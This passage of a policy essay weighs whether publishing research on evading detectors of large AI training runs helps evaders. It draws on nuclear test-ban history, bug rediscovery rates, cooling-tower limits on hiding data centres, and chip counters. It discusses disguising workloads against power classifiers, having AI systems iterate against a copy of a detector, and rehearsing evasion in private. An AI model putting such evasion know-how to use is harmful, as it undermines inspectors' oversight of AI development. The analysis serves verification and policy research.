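The second episode involved actual research into evasion. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to decide whether instruments could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Underground explosions were the hard part because a small one looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The scientists had measurements from only one fully contained underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT). They still recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, which they expected to identify about 90% of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion.

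Edward Teller, the physicist who ran Livermore, opposed a nuclear test ban and deeply distrusted the Soviet Union. He asked scientists at Livermore and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, to look for ways a clever violator could evade the detection network. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes most of their ideas as impractical and some as fanciful.

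Then Albert Latter of RAND returned to the idea of setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which the physicist Hans Bethe had raised in Geneva and dismissed. Bethe, who favoured a ban, had calculated that a cavity wouldn't muffle the explosion. Latter redid the calculation with pencil and paper and concluded that a big enough cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of several hundred. The usual figure became 300. At that factor, the network would miss an explosion 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Barth in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Latter presented the theory to President Eisenhower's science advisers in January 1959, and they, including Bethe, accepted it.

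The US government kept the theory secret for most of that year. Jacobson and Stein report that one reason was the fear that publishing it would tell the Soviet Union how to cheat. Because of the secrecy, Americans who doubted the network couldn't mention their main worry, so they argued from some new seismic measurements that worried them less. Supporters of a ban couldn't respond to the theory because they hadn't heard it.

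In early December 1959, at a second round of technical talks in Geneva, Bethe and Latter explained the still-secret theory to the Soviet scientists. The American public did not learn of it until 22 December. The US government had in effect decided that the Soviet Union, the possible evader, had to know, because otherwise the government couldn't explain why it wanted stricter controls.

Bethe said later that he felt "deeply embarrassed" because the presentation implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists first attacked the theory, and one suggested that a cavity might strengthen the signal. After several meetings they accepted the calculation but said nobody had shown that the method would work in practice. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet side was outraged and asked why a country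 serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways to evade it.

The question was fair to ask of Teller, who didn't want the agreement, but it was a bad argument against Latter's calculation, which was correct in principle whoever had commissioned it.

The Soviet Union probably would not have discovered on its own in 1959 that cavities could help hide a nuclear test, but it probably would have within the decade. Bethe thought its scientists seemed "stunned", though they had heard about cavities the year before, along with his mistaken reason for dismissing them. One physicist corrected the mistake by hand in at most a few months. The Soviet weapons programme had very good physicists, and a government planning a secret test would have had strong reason to look into cavities. This conclusion is inferred from how easy the work was, not from Soviet documents.

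### What the theory did to the talks and to seismology

The talks of December 1959 ended without agreement, and the muffling theory was only one cause. In January the Americans had reported that, judging by their latest underground tests, at least ten times as many earthquakes could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion as the experts had estimated. The two delegations argued over which seismographs to trust, which data points to leave out and how to define the magnitude of an explosion. Barth found that every scientist sided with his own government, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable.

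The diplomats avoided the dispute for a while by setting a threshold. In February 1960 the United States proposed a test ban that excluded underground explosions too weak to detect reliably, and in March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that both sides also suspend the smaller tests. Soon afterwards, Time reported that leading American experts had told Congress that the art of concealing small explosions was "fast outstripping the infant science of detection".

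American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support before 1960. Government funding rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, according to Barth, and paid for, among other things, a standard network of about 125 stations around the world. The network recorded earthquakes as well as bombs, and its data helped geologists establish that the continents move.

The muffling theory strengthened a case for funding that already existed. The White House appointed the panel that recommended the money because of new seismic measurements. According to Jacobson and Stein, it did so on 28 December 1958, some weeks before Latter presented his theory, and added concealment to the panel's remit in late February. Richards and Zavales say the theory helped prompt the appointment, but those dates don't fit that. The panel thought that a cavity would probably reduce an explosion's apparent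 size about tenfold, which was far less alarming than 300-fold.

The few experiments since then have mostly supported the panel. The United States fired a small device in a cavity in 1966, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity that could only partly muffle it. The signal was 12 to 15 times weaker, and stations as far away as Canada still recorded it. An American test in 1985 may also have been muffled, by an unknown amount.

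The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) called the data very sparse. It noted with some surprise that the United States had never thought the question important enough to pay for larger nuclear experiments, even though people had cited muffling as a main obstacle to a ban for 50 years. Its seismologists concluded that strongly muffled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons weren't credible for the countries that worry the United States, and that existing instruments would probably detect them. They estimated that a fully muffled one-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 15 tons, which the international network can detect at Russia's Arctic test site. Experts generally agree that muffling is impractical above 10 kilotons.

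Apart from testing below the limit of detection, the National Research Council considered only two methods of evasion worth serious discussion, and muffling was one of them. So Teller's scientists had found a real weakness, but the first estimate of its size was about four times the best result anyone has measured.

No government is known to have hidden a nuclear test in this way. This is only weak evidence that the disclosure was harmless, because from 1963 underground tests were legal for the nuclear powers, so they had little reason to hide one.

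### Three inspections or seven

Underground nuclear tests were legal because the negotiators never agreed on how to check a ban on them. By the end of 1962 they were arguing mainly about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits. The United States had been asking for eight to ten and came down to seven in February 1963, but the Soviet Union wouldn't go above three.

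Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. In October 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had privately told a Soviet scientist that if the Soviet Union accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably lower the number it asked for. Khrushchev seems to have taken this to mean that three would be enough, and he persuaded his ministers on that basis. He said afterwards that he felt betrayed.

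Seven wasn't a scientific result either. Wiesner thought five would be enough, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing to accept six. The American negotiator, William Foster, argued that a country has to save one or two inspections until the end of the year to deter late cheating, so a quota of three would leave only one for most of the year. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the disagreement wasn't only about the number. The Soviet Union refused to discuss how the inspections would work until the West accepted its figure, and Jacobson and Stein doubt that the US Senate would have ratified a complete ban anyway.

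In 1960 the Americans thought that 20 inspections a year would cover about 30% of the unidentified events in the Soviet Union, which implies about 67 events. At that rate seven inspections would cover about 10% of them and three about 4%, so neither quota would have been much of a check unless the inspectors could tell which events to visit first. These estimates turned out to be far too pessimistic. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the true figure was approximately zero. Three inspections would have been plenty for ordinary explosions of that size, though smaller or muffled ones would have left more events in doubt.

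The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted, and that the network proposed in 1958 would have been about ten times better than that.

The fear of evasion therefore did more visible damage than evasion did. An untested theory and a gloomy reading of thin data made a complete ban look impossible to check, and opponents of a ban had every reason to repeat both. Their effects can't be separated from those of Cold War distrust and American domestic politics. Still, verification researchers could learn from the episode to measure what an evasion costs and how well it works before announcing it. Rahman and Tajdari didn't measure what their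 disguises cost, so a politician could quote their 6% detection rate to argue that detection is hopeless, without saying how much an evader would have to spend.

Keeping the theory secret for longer wouldn't have solved this problem. The officials who set the American position already knew the theory, and only the people who might have challenged them did not.

### Looking for a rate

We can't tell from these two episodes how often disclosure helps an evader. Historians know about them because something went wrong in each, and nobody has counted the times a government revealed something about a detector and its rival did nothing in response. Evasion that succeeded and stayed secret is, almost by definition, missing from the record. Both episodes also involve states with nuclear laboratories, not companies, and computer chips differ from bombs in ways that matter for detection.

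Researchers can come closer to measuring a rate in software security, because they can check how often two people find the same flaw. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 secret software flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws each year. The same year, Trey Herr and Bruce Schneier used a larger set of reported flaws and estimated a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% a year. If rates like these applied to gaps in detectors and stayed constant, the chance of somebody independently finding a given gap within ten years would be about 44% at the lower rate and at least 80% at the higher ones.

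These figures are the chances that anyone finds the flaw, so the chance that one particular evader finds it should be lower. But a developer planning to hide a billion-dollar training run would concentrate on the few detectors in its way, and hardly anyone gives a random piece of software that much attention. If the flaw is slow to repair, the range is wide enough to justify either publishing it or keeping it secret. If it is in a classifier that inspectors can retrain in days, even the lower figure favours telling someone who can fix it.

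### What companies find out for their own reasons

Evaders would almost certainly learn some techniques without detection research, because companies already develop them for commercial reasons. The clearest example is training a model across several sites.

A developer may want to split a training run across sites because no single site can get enough electricity, or because it already owns chips in different places. Smaller companies hope to pool scattered chips instead of paying for a large data centre. Links between sites are much slower than links within one, so engineers have spent years developing training methods that need less communication. Google was publishing such methods by 2016, when it wanted phones to help improve a model without sending users' data to its servers. By 2023 it was training its largest Gemini model in more than one data centre.

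Nobody developed these methods to evade inspectors, but they make satellites and site visits less useful for verification because large training runs depend less on large buildings. Published runs of this kind are still much smaller than frontier runs, but developers have strong commercial reasons to enlarge them.

Verification researchers have taken their evidence from research on training across sites, not the other way round. When Seferis and Fist named such training as the case in which their scheme would fail, they were reporting a trend in another field. So was MIRI when it amended the definition in its draft treaty. They added the connection to a rule by showing how much room a particular legal definition leaves for evasion. An engineer who already trains models across sites could probably see this by reading the definition. A small company with less experience would get more from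 Rahman's simulator, which does the calculations.

Suppressing the verification papers would therefore do almost nothing to slow the spread of these methods, and regulators would lose warning of them, so I see little case for secrecy. The balance could change if governments signed something like the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which restricts research into training methods that would work outside monitored sites. Companies would then stop publishing such work, and evaders would learn relatively more from a verification paper that discussed it, though everything published before the treaty would still be available.

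The same argument applies to some of what detectors measure, such as the differences in power draw that Microsoft's engineers noticed while planning electricity use.

Disguising a training run slows it down, and companies want their chips to run fast, so no commercial laboratory would develop a disguise in the ordinary course of business, let alone publish one. If verification researchers hadn't written about disguises, an evader would have had to invent its own.

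That might not have taken a large developer long, since Rahman and Tajdari's experiments needed very little hardware. But most of the disguises they tried rarely escaped the retrained classifier, and they found the most successful one only after they let the evader study how the classifier worked. A cloud customer who had never seen the classifier would have had a much harder search. With the paper, such a customer can learn which disguises failed and which one worked best.

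The claim that evaders would learn the same things anyway is strong for training across sites. For disguising a training run, it is reasonable if the evader is a large developer or a state, but weak if the evader is a small company with no access to the detector.

### Asking an AI system to do it

AI could make that last group much less important. If a small company can ask an AI system to find the weaknesses in a detector, it no longer needs the paper. No published experiment seems to have tested this for detectors of training runs, so the evidence comes from related fields.

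The most relevant case is cryptography. Anthropic's model Claude found the attack on HAWK, and Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in methods in everyday use. Two companies getting such results at about the same time suggests that independent discovery becomes fairly quick once models are good enough. The evidence would be much stronger if they had found the same weaknesses, but the companies haven't said whether they did.

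An AI system should be well suited to defeating a public classifier, partly because it can check its own work. It can write a disguise, run it, see how the classifier labels it and try again. At about five minutes of chip time per attempt, a single server with eight chips could make roughly 2,300 attempts a day. The AI system would still have to produce useful training, and a short run can't show whether a disguise would keep working for three months.

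An AI system's skill at mathematics may not carry over completely to work on detectors. An attack on a cipher can be checked on paper, but a detector's performance depends on how real chips, cables and meters behave. An AI system working on a power probe would need somebody to build the probe. It also couldn't test against a classifier that runs only on the inspectors' computers, so it would have to practise on a copy that might not be close enough.

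As AI systems improve, a written description of a weakness in detection helps evaders less, because their AI could have found the weakness itself. A working copy of the inspectors' detector helps them more, because their AI needs it to practise evading detection. Publishing papers while withholding the deployed detector therefore looks like a better policy as models get stronger.

A fairly cheap experiment would help show how much evaders learn from the papers. Researchers could take an AI system whose training data ended before the classifier studies appeared, give it a classifier but no description of any disguise, and count how often it comes up with the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari published. They would need to release only the count.

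## How monitoring compute differs from verifying other agreements

An evader with a copy of a detector can test disguises against it in private and lose nothing when one fails. A government that practised hiding a nuclear test took a bigger risk, because a rival's seismographs might record the attempt. Some other differences between compute and bombs, uranium or germs help inspectors.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect how easily governments can agree to limit it. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how deeply both the armed forces and civilian industry rely on it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. If the technology is highly integrated, a close inspection also reveals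 a great deal unrelated to cheating. Vaynman and Volpe claim that technology matters when other things are equal, not that it determines whether states cooperate.

A War on the Rocks article contrasts missiles in silos with biological weapons. Satellites can count silos because they are large, stay in place and don't look like anything else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and its factory may contain trade secrets. This is one reason the 1972 convention banning biological weapons still has no inspectorate, though disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls also hurt the negotiations. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned its scale mainly from scientists who left for Britain in 1989 and the United States in 1992.

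War on the Rocks places AI compute between these two cases. A cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation that uses a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

| | What gives the activity away | Does permitted work look similar? | Can an evader rehearse unseen? | What published detection research offers an evader |
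|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | Shock waves that travel thousands of kilometres | Seldom, except for small explosions | Only on a small scale | Little, without a safe way to try it out |
| Nuclear material | Radiation and traces on surfaces | Partly, but measurements separate the two | Partly, at the risk of leaving traces | Little, because traces are hard to remove |
| Biological weapons | Very little | Yes | Yes | Little, because there are few detectors to evade |
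| Large training runs | Power use, heat and buildings | Yes, often exactly | Yes | More, especially from a working copy |

The entries on look-alike work for biological weapons and training runs are based on Vaynman and Volpe and on War on the Rocks. The last two columns are inferences, since neither source discusses rehearsal or the publication of detection research.

### Practising in private

In the winter of 1959–60, American scientists set off chemical charges of up to about a ton in a Louisiana salt mine to test the theory that an underground cavity can muffle an explosion. They could confirm the principle without a nuclear device, but the experiments couldn't show how well a cavity would hide a bomb a thousand times bigger. A government that tried to hide a nuclear test this way would discover a failure at the same time as its rivals.

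A developer can test disguises on the same type of chip that it will use for the real run, and a failed disguise sets off an alarm only on its own computer. Suppose that one disguise in 20 works against a given detector. A developer that uses an untested disguise on a real run has a 5% chance of success. If it can test 20 disguises first, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

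These invented figures apply only if the evader's copy matches the inspectors' detector. If a disguise that beats the copy beats the real detector only half the time, the evader's chance of success falls to 32%, which is still six times the chance of a blind attempt.

Scale makes rehearsal difficult here too. A disguise that works on eight chips may fail when 10,000 chips run together and a meter measures the whole site. Few developers own a site that large, and once inspectors have installed their meters, a full-scale rehearsal there is itself a violation that they might detect. Developers can practise most safely before an agreement starts, when nobody is monitoring them. Inspectors would therefore benefit from changing their detectors after the agreement takes effect, so that any earlier practice was against an old version.

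### Work that looks the same and leaves nothing behind

Reactor fuel and bomb material come from the same centrifuges, but inspectors can tell them apart by measuring enrichment. Most reactor fuel contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons material about 90%. Two training runs, however, may perform exactly the same calculation and differ only in when they stop. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a run that stopped at 9 × 10^25 would comply, but the same run would break the rule if it continued for another week or two. Inspectors can't detect this difference from a reading at a single moment, so they have to add up the computation over time.

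Classifiers and disguises are both less useful at a site that is allowed to train small models. Training there is not suspicious in itself, so an evader would be more interested in the margin of error in the inspectors' accounts than in disguising what its chips are doing.

Nuclear inspectors have worked with measurement error for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant separates eight tonnes a year from spent fuel and measures it with an error of 1%, its accounts are uncertain by about 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency compensates with cameras, seals and frequent visits. It publishes both the 8-kilogram figure and target values for the accuracy of its measurements, so potential cheats can find out how precise the accounts of even the best-established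 inspectorate are.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before it let IAEA inspectors swab the surfaces. Iran knew what the inspectors were looking for, yet the samples contained particles of enriched uranium that didn't fit its account. A training run leaves no such residue on the chips. Its only lasting products are the model, a file the developer can copy and move, and digital records that the developer's own computers produced.

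A data center operator can falsify records of computation much more easily than a nuclear plant operator can remove uranium dust. According to Ansari, existing chips have counters that track operations and power use, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software may be able to alter them. Ansari argues that governance hardware only has to make tampering evident afterwards, not impossible, which is the standard the IAEA applies.

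The IAEA's metal seals show how a published design can meet that standard. Each seal has random scratches inside its cap, which inspectors photograph before using the seal and compare when it comes back. The design can be public because a forger would still have to reproduce the scratches. Ansari mentions a possible equivalent that would identify each chip by tiny accidental differences in how it was made, but the idea needs more research.

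In their 1972 arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use deliberate concealment that hindered monitoring by each other's satellites. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a similar commitment would help remote sensing of data centres. An AI agreement could extend this to software by prohibiting the disguise of workloads, whatever they contain. Publishing a disguise would then help inspectors, because disguises slow training and an honest company would have little reason to run one. This last point is an inference, and it holds only if inspectors can recognise the disguise.

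### Why a closer look exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access that reassures one government can expose another's vulnerabilities. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without revealing those vulnerabilities. According to War on the Rocks, this conflict between transparency and security is worst where satellites aren't enough and inspectors have to enter buildings that contain both permitted and prohibited work. Large data centres fit this description fairly well.

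Inspectors checking a declared run might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers would also show how quickly the country could turn its computers to military use, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. Even a series of summary compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined it with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. The inspected side also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data that inspectors store today.

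The article in War on the Rocks calls the remedy filterability, meaning that evidence of compliance should be technically separable from everything else, and that the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, whether this could work against a hostile state is conjecture.

Measurements differ in how much they expose. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, so these images expose little. A meter that reads a whole site's power twice a second exposes more. A probe that takes millions of power readings a second from a single chip exposes much more, and computer security researchers have extracted encryption keys from such readings. Governments are therefore most likely to refuse the most informative detectors.

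The conflict also affects who gets to see the detector. A device could send its raw readings to the inspectors, who would keep the classifier in their own offices and retrain it whenever they liked, but the readings would carry the site's secrets with them. Or the device could analyse the readings on the spot and send out only a verdict. That protects the site's secrets, but it puts the classifier inside the operator's building, and the operator's government would insist on examining it. Protecting the operator's secrets therefore tends to expose the inspectors' classifier. Coe and Vaynman don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their argument.

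Baker and colleagues propose getting around part of the problem with a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The cluster would take in confidential data and release only an agreed result. Inspectors might be able to run a private classifier there, but the operator would have to accept a program it hadn't read, and that program could secretly leak information through its verdicts. Baker and colleagues list building trusted clusters among the work still to be done.

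### Ten thousand chips

Some differences favour the inspectors. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale AI development requires physical equipment, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A frontier training site is also harder to hide than the plutonium for a bomb, which would fit in a lunchbox, because the site uses as much power as a town.

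Koopmanschap and Barten investigated how small a site can get before this advantage disappears. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. The first two tasks become more expensive as sites get smaller, but as a last resort governments can always cut the power to a monitored site they don't trust or halt production at a factory they can't track. They have no such last resort against a site that nobody has found.

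The estimate that hidden capacity becomes hard to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if the owner doesn't try to conceal it, rests mainly on cooling equipment. At that size, about 10 megawatts, operators usually install cooling towers or large water chillers, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips need a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a small building with a row of towers looks odd from above.

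A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records also become less helpful as sites get smaller. Perhaps a thousand data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone are in the same class as a 100-kilowatt site.

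The reasoning about cooling is more convincing than the experiment that supports it. The four sites the satellite-image classifier missed drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample evidently contained no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real detection limit could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often it labelled an ordinary building a data centre. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so even a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would leave analysts almost 600 buildings to investigate.

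Knowing where to look is a separate difficulty. Epoch AI's researchers search news reports and databases before they look at images, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes their warning that many data centres under 100 megawatts could escape notice and together provide significant computing power. The classifier began to work at 10 megawatts, a tenth of that size.

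Deliberate concealment makes compute harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. At top rated speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in under six days. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that sensors could pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even underground, but only from nearby. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test on another continent, but these sensors can only confirm a suspicion about a particular site.

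A developer could use the 10,000-chip estimate to work out roughly how small to build, but could also do so from a manufacturer's catalogue of cooling equipment. The estimate is more useful to governments, because it suggests that a treaty with a low compute limit can't rely on satellites.

### A few factories

Governments that know where the chips went can avoid much of the search for buildings. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips (14-nanometre class or better) as of 2023, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible for now. If every new chip is tracked from the factory, inspectors have to find hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. Publishing this method barely helps evaders, because it depends on control of the supply chain rather than on a signal they could suppress.

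But that first search could be large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power. Even the lowest figure would fill 29 sites of 10,000 chips. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, which could declare them. The upper end of the estimate is more than five times the lower end, so it mainly shows how poorly outsiders can track chips after they leave the factory.

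Hidden chips become obsolete much faster than hidden plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a government that hides some indefinitely keeps the option of building a bomb. Chips fail, and better ones replace them within a few years. If an agreement stopped new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, a hidden cluster would fall further behind the declared ones every year. This comparison is an inference, and it holds only if hidden chips don't become more useful for some other reason.

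### Better algorithms shrink the run

Algorithmic progress gradually weakens a rule based on FLOP, even if everybody obeys it. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed number of chips can train a better model each year.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Californian law sets its threshold at that level, and a developer that trains a frontier model below it has no need to evade a detector.

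Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家). If analysts who follow the industry closely couldn't estimate the size of these runs, a foreign inspectorate without access probably couldn't either. McCandlish also said that the 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models, and that since June Anthropic had recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers.

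A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would also make detection harder. At top rated speed, 10,000 H100s take 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 1,000 H100s reach 10^25 in the same time. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a developer could therefore train the same model at a site that satellites usually can't spot instead of one that they usually can. This would take about two years if efficiency tripled every year. After about four years, a hundred H100s in a shipping container could train that model in the same 58 days.

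Uranium enrichment went through a similar change. Early plants, which pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, were enormous and used about 50 times as much electricity as modern centrifuges for the same work. Centrifuge plants fit into fairly ordinary buildings or under mountains. Western intelligence agencies still found Iran's underground plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. Detection remained possible without its most obvious signal, but it came to depend more on spies and on tracking parts. Detection of AI training runs may change in the same way, and published research on power meters and cooling towers would then matter less to both monitors and evaders.

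A lower limit also covers smaller companies, which gain more from published code than rich developers do. Algorithmic progress therefore makes detection research less useful to evaders if the limit stays the same, and more useful if governments lower it to keep up.

Governments could regulate something other than FLOP. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers train it further on tasks such as coding. Kaplan replied that this later training can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports his comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss (0.876, against 0.902 for o3), so a limit on loss would have applied to it first, even though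 o3 scored higher on an index of general capability (149, against 137 for GPT-4.5).

Power meters can't measure a model's loss or capability. To measure those, inspectors would need access to the model, or they would need auditors inside the company, which is one of Kaplan's proposals. Evading a workload classifier would then matter less, but inspectors would see far more of what companies and governments want to protect.

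### How quickly inspectors can repair a detector

Changing chips takes years, much longer than the days needed to retrain a classifier. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in compute meters, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. The total, five and a half to eight years, would be long enough for 20 to 29 frontier runs of 100 days each.

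In the earlier model, which uses invented detection rates, when a gap takes five and a half years of a ten-year agreement to repair, publishing it immediately is worthwhile only if the evader has at least a 60% chance of finding it alone. This threshold rises to 82% for an eight-year repair, compared with about 12% for a classifier.

Nuclear inspectors were slow to fix their system even when hardware wasn't an obstacle. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while passing its inspections, which covered only declared material. The agency's board approved a stronger model agreement in 1997, but each state then had to accept it separately. Iran signed it in 2003 but has never ratified it.

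An AI inspectorate could face the same problem with software. If every government had the right to examine and approve each new version of a classifier, a fix that takes days in the laboratory could take months. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing in advance how inspectors may update their software, or by keeping the classifier on the inspectors' own computers. The second option requires governments to hand over raw readings, which brings back the conflict between transparency and security.
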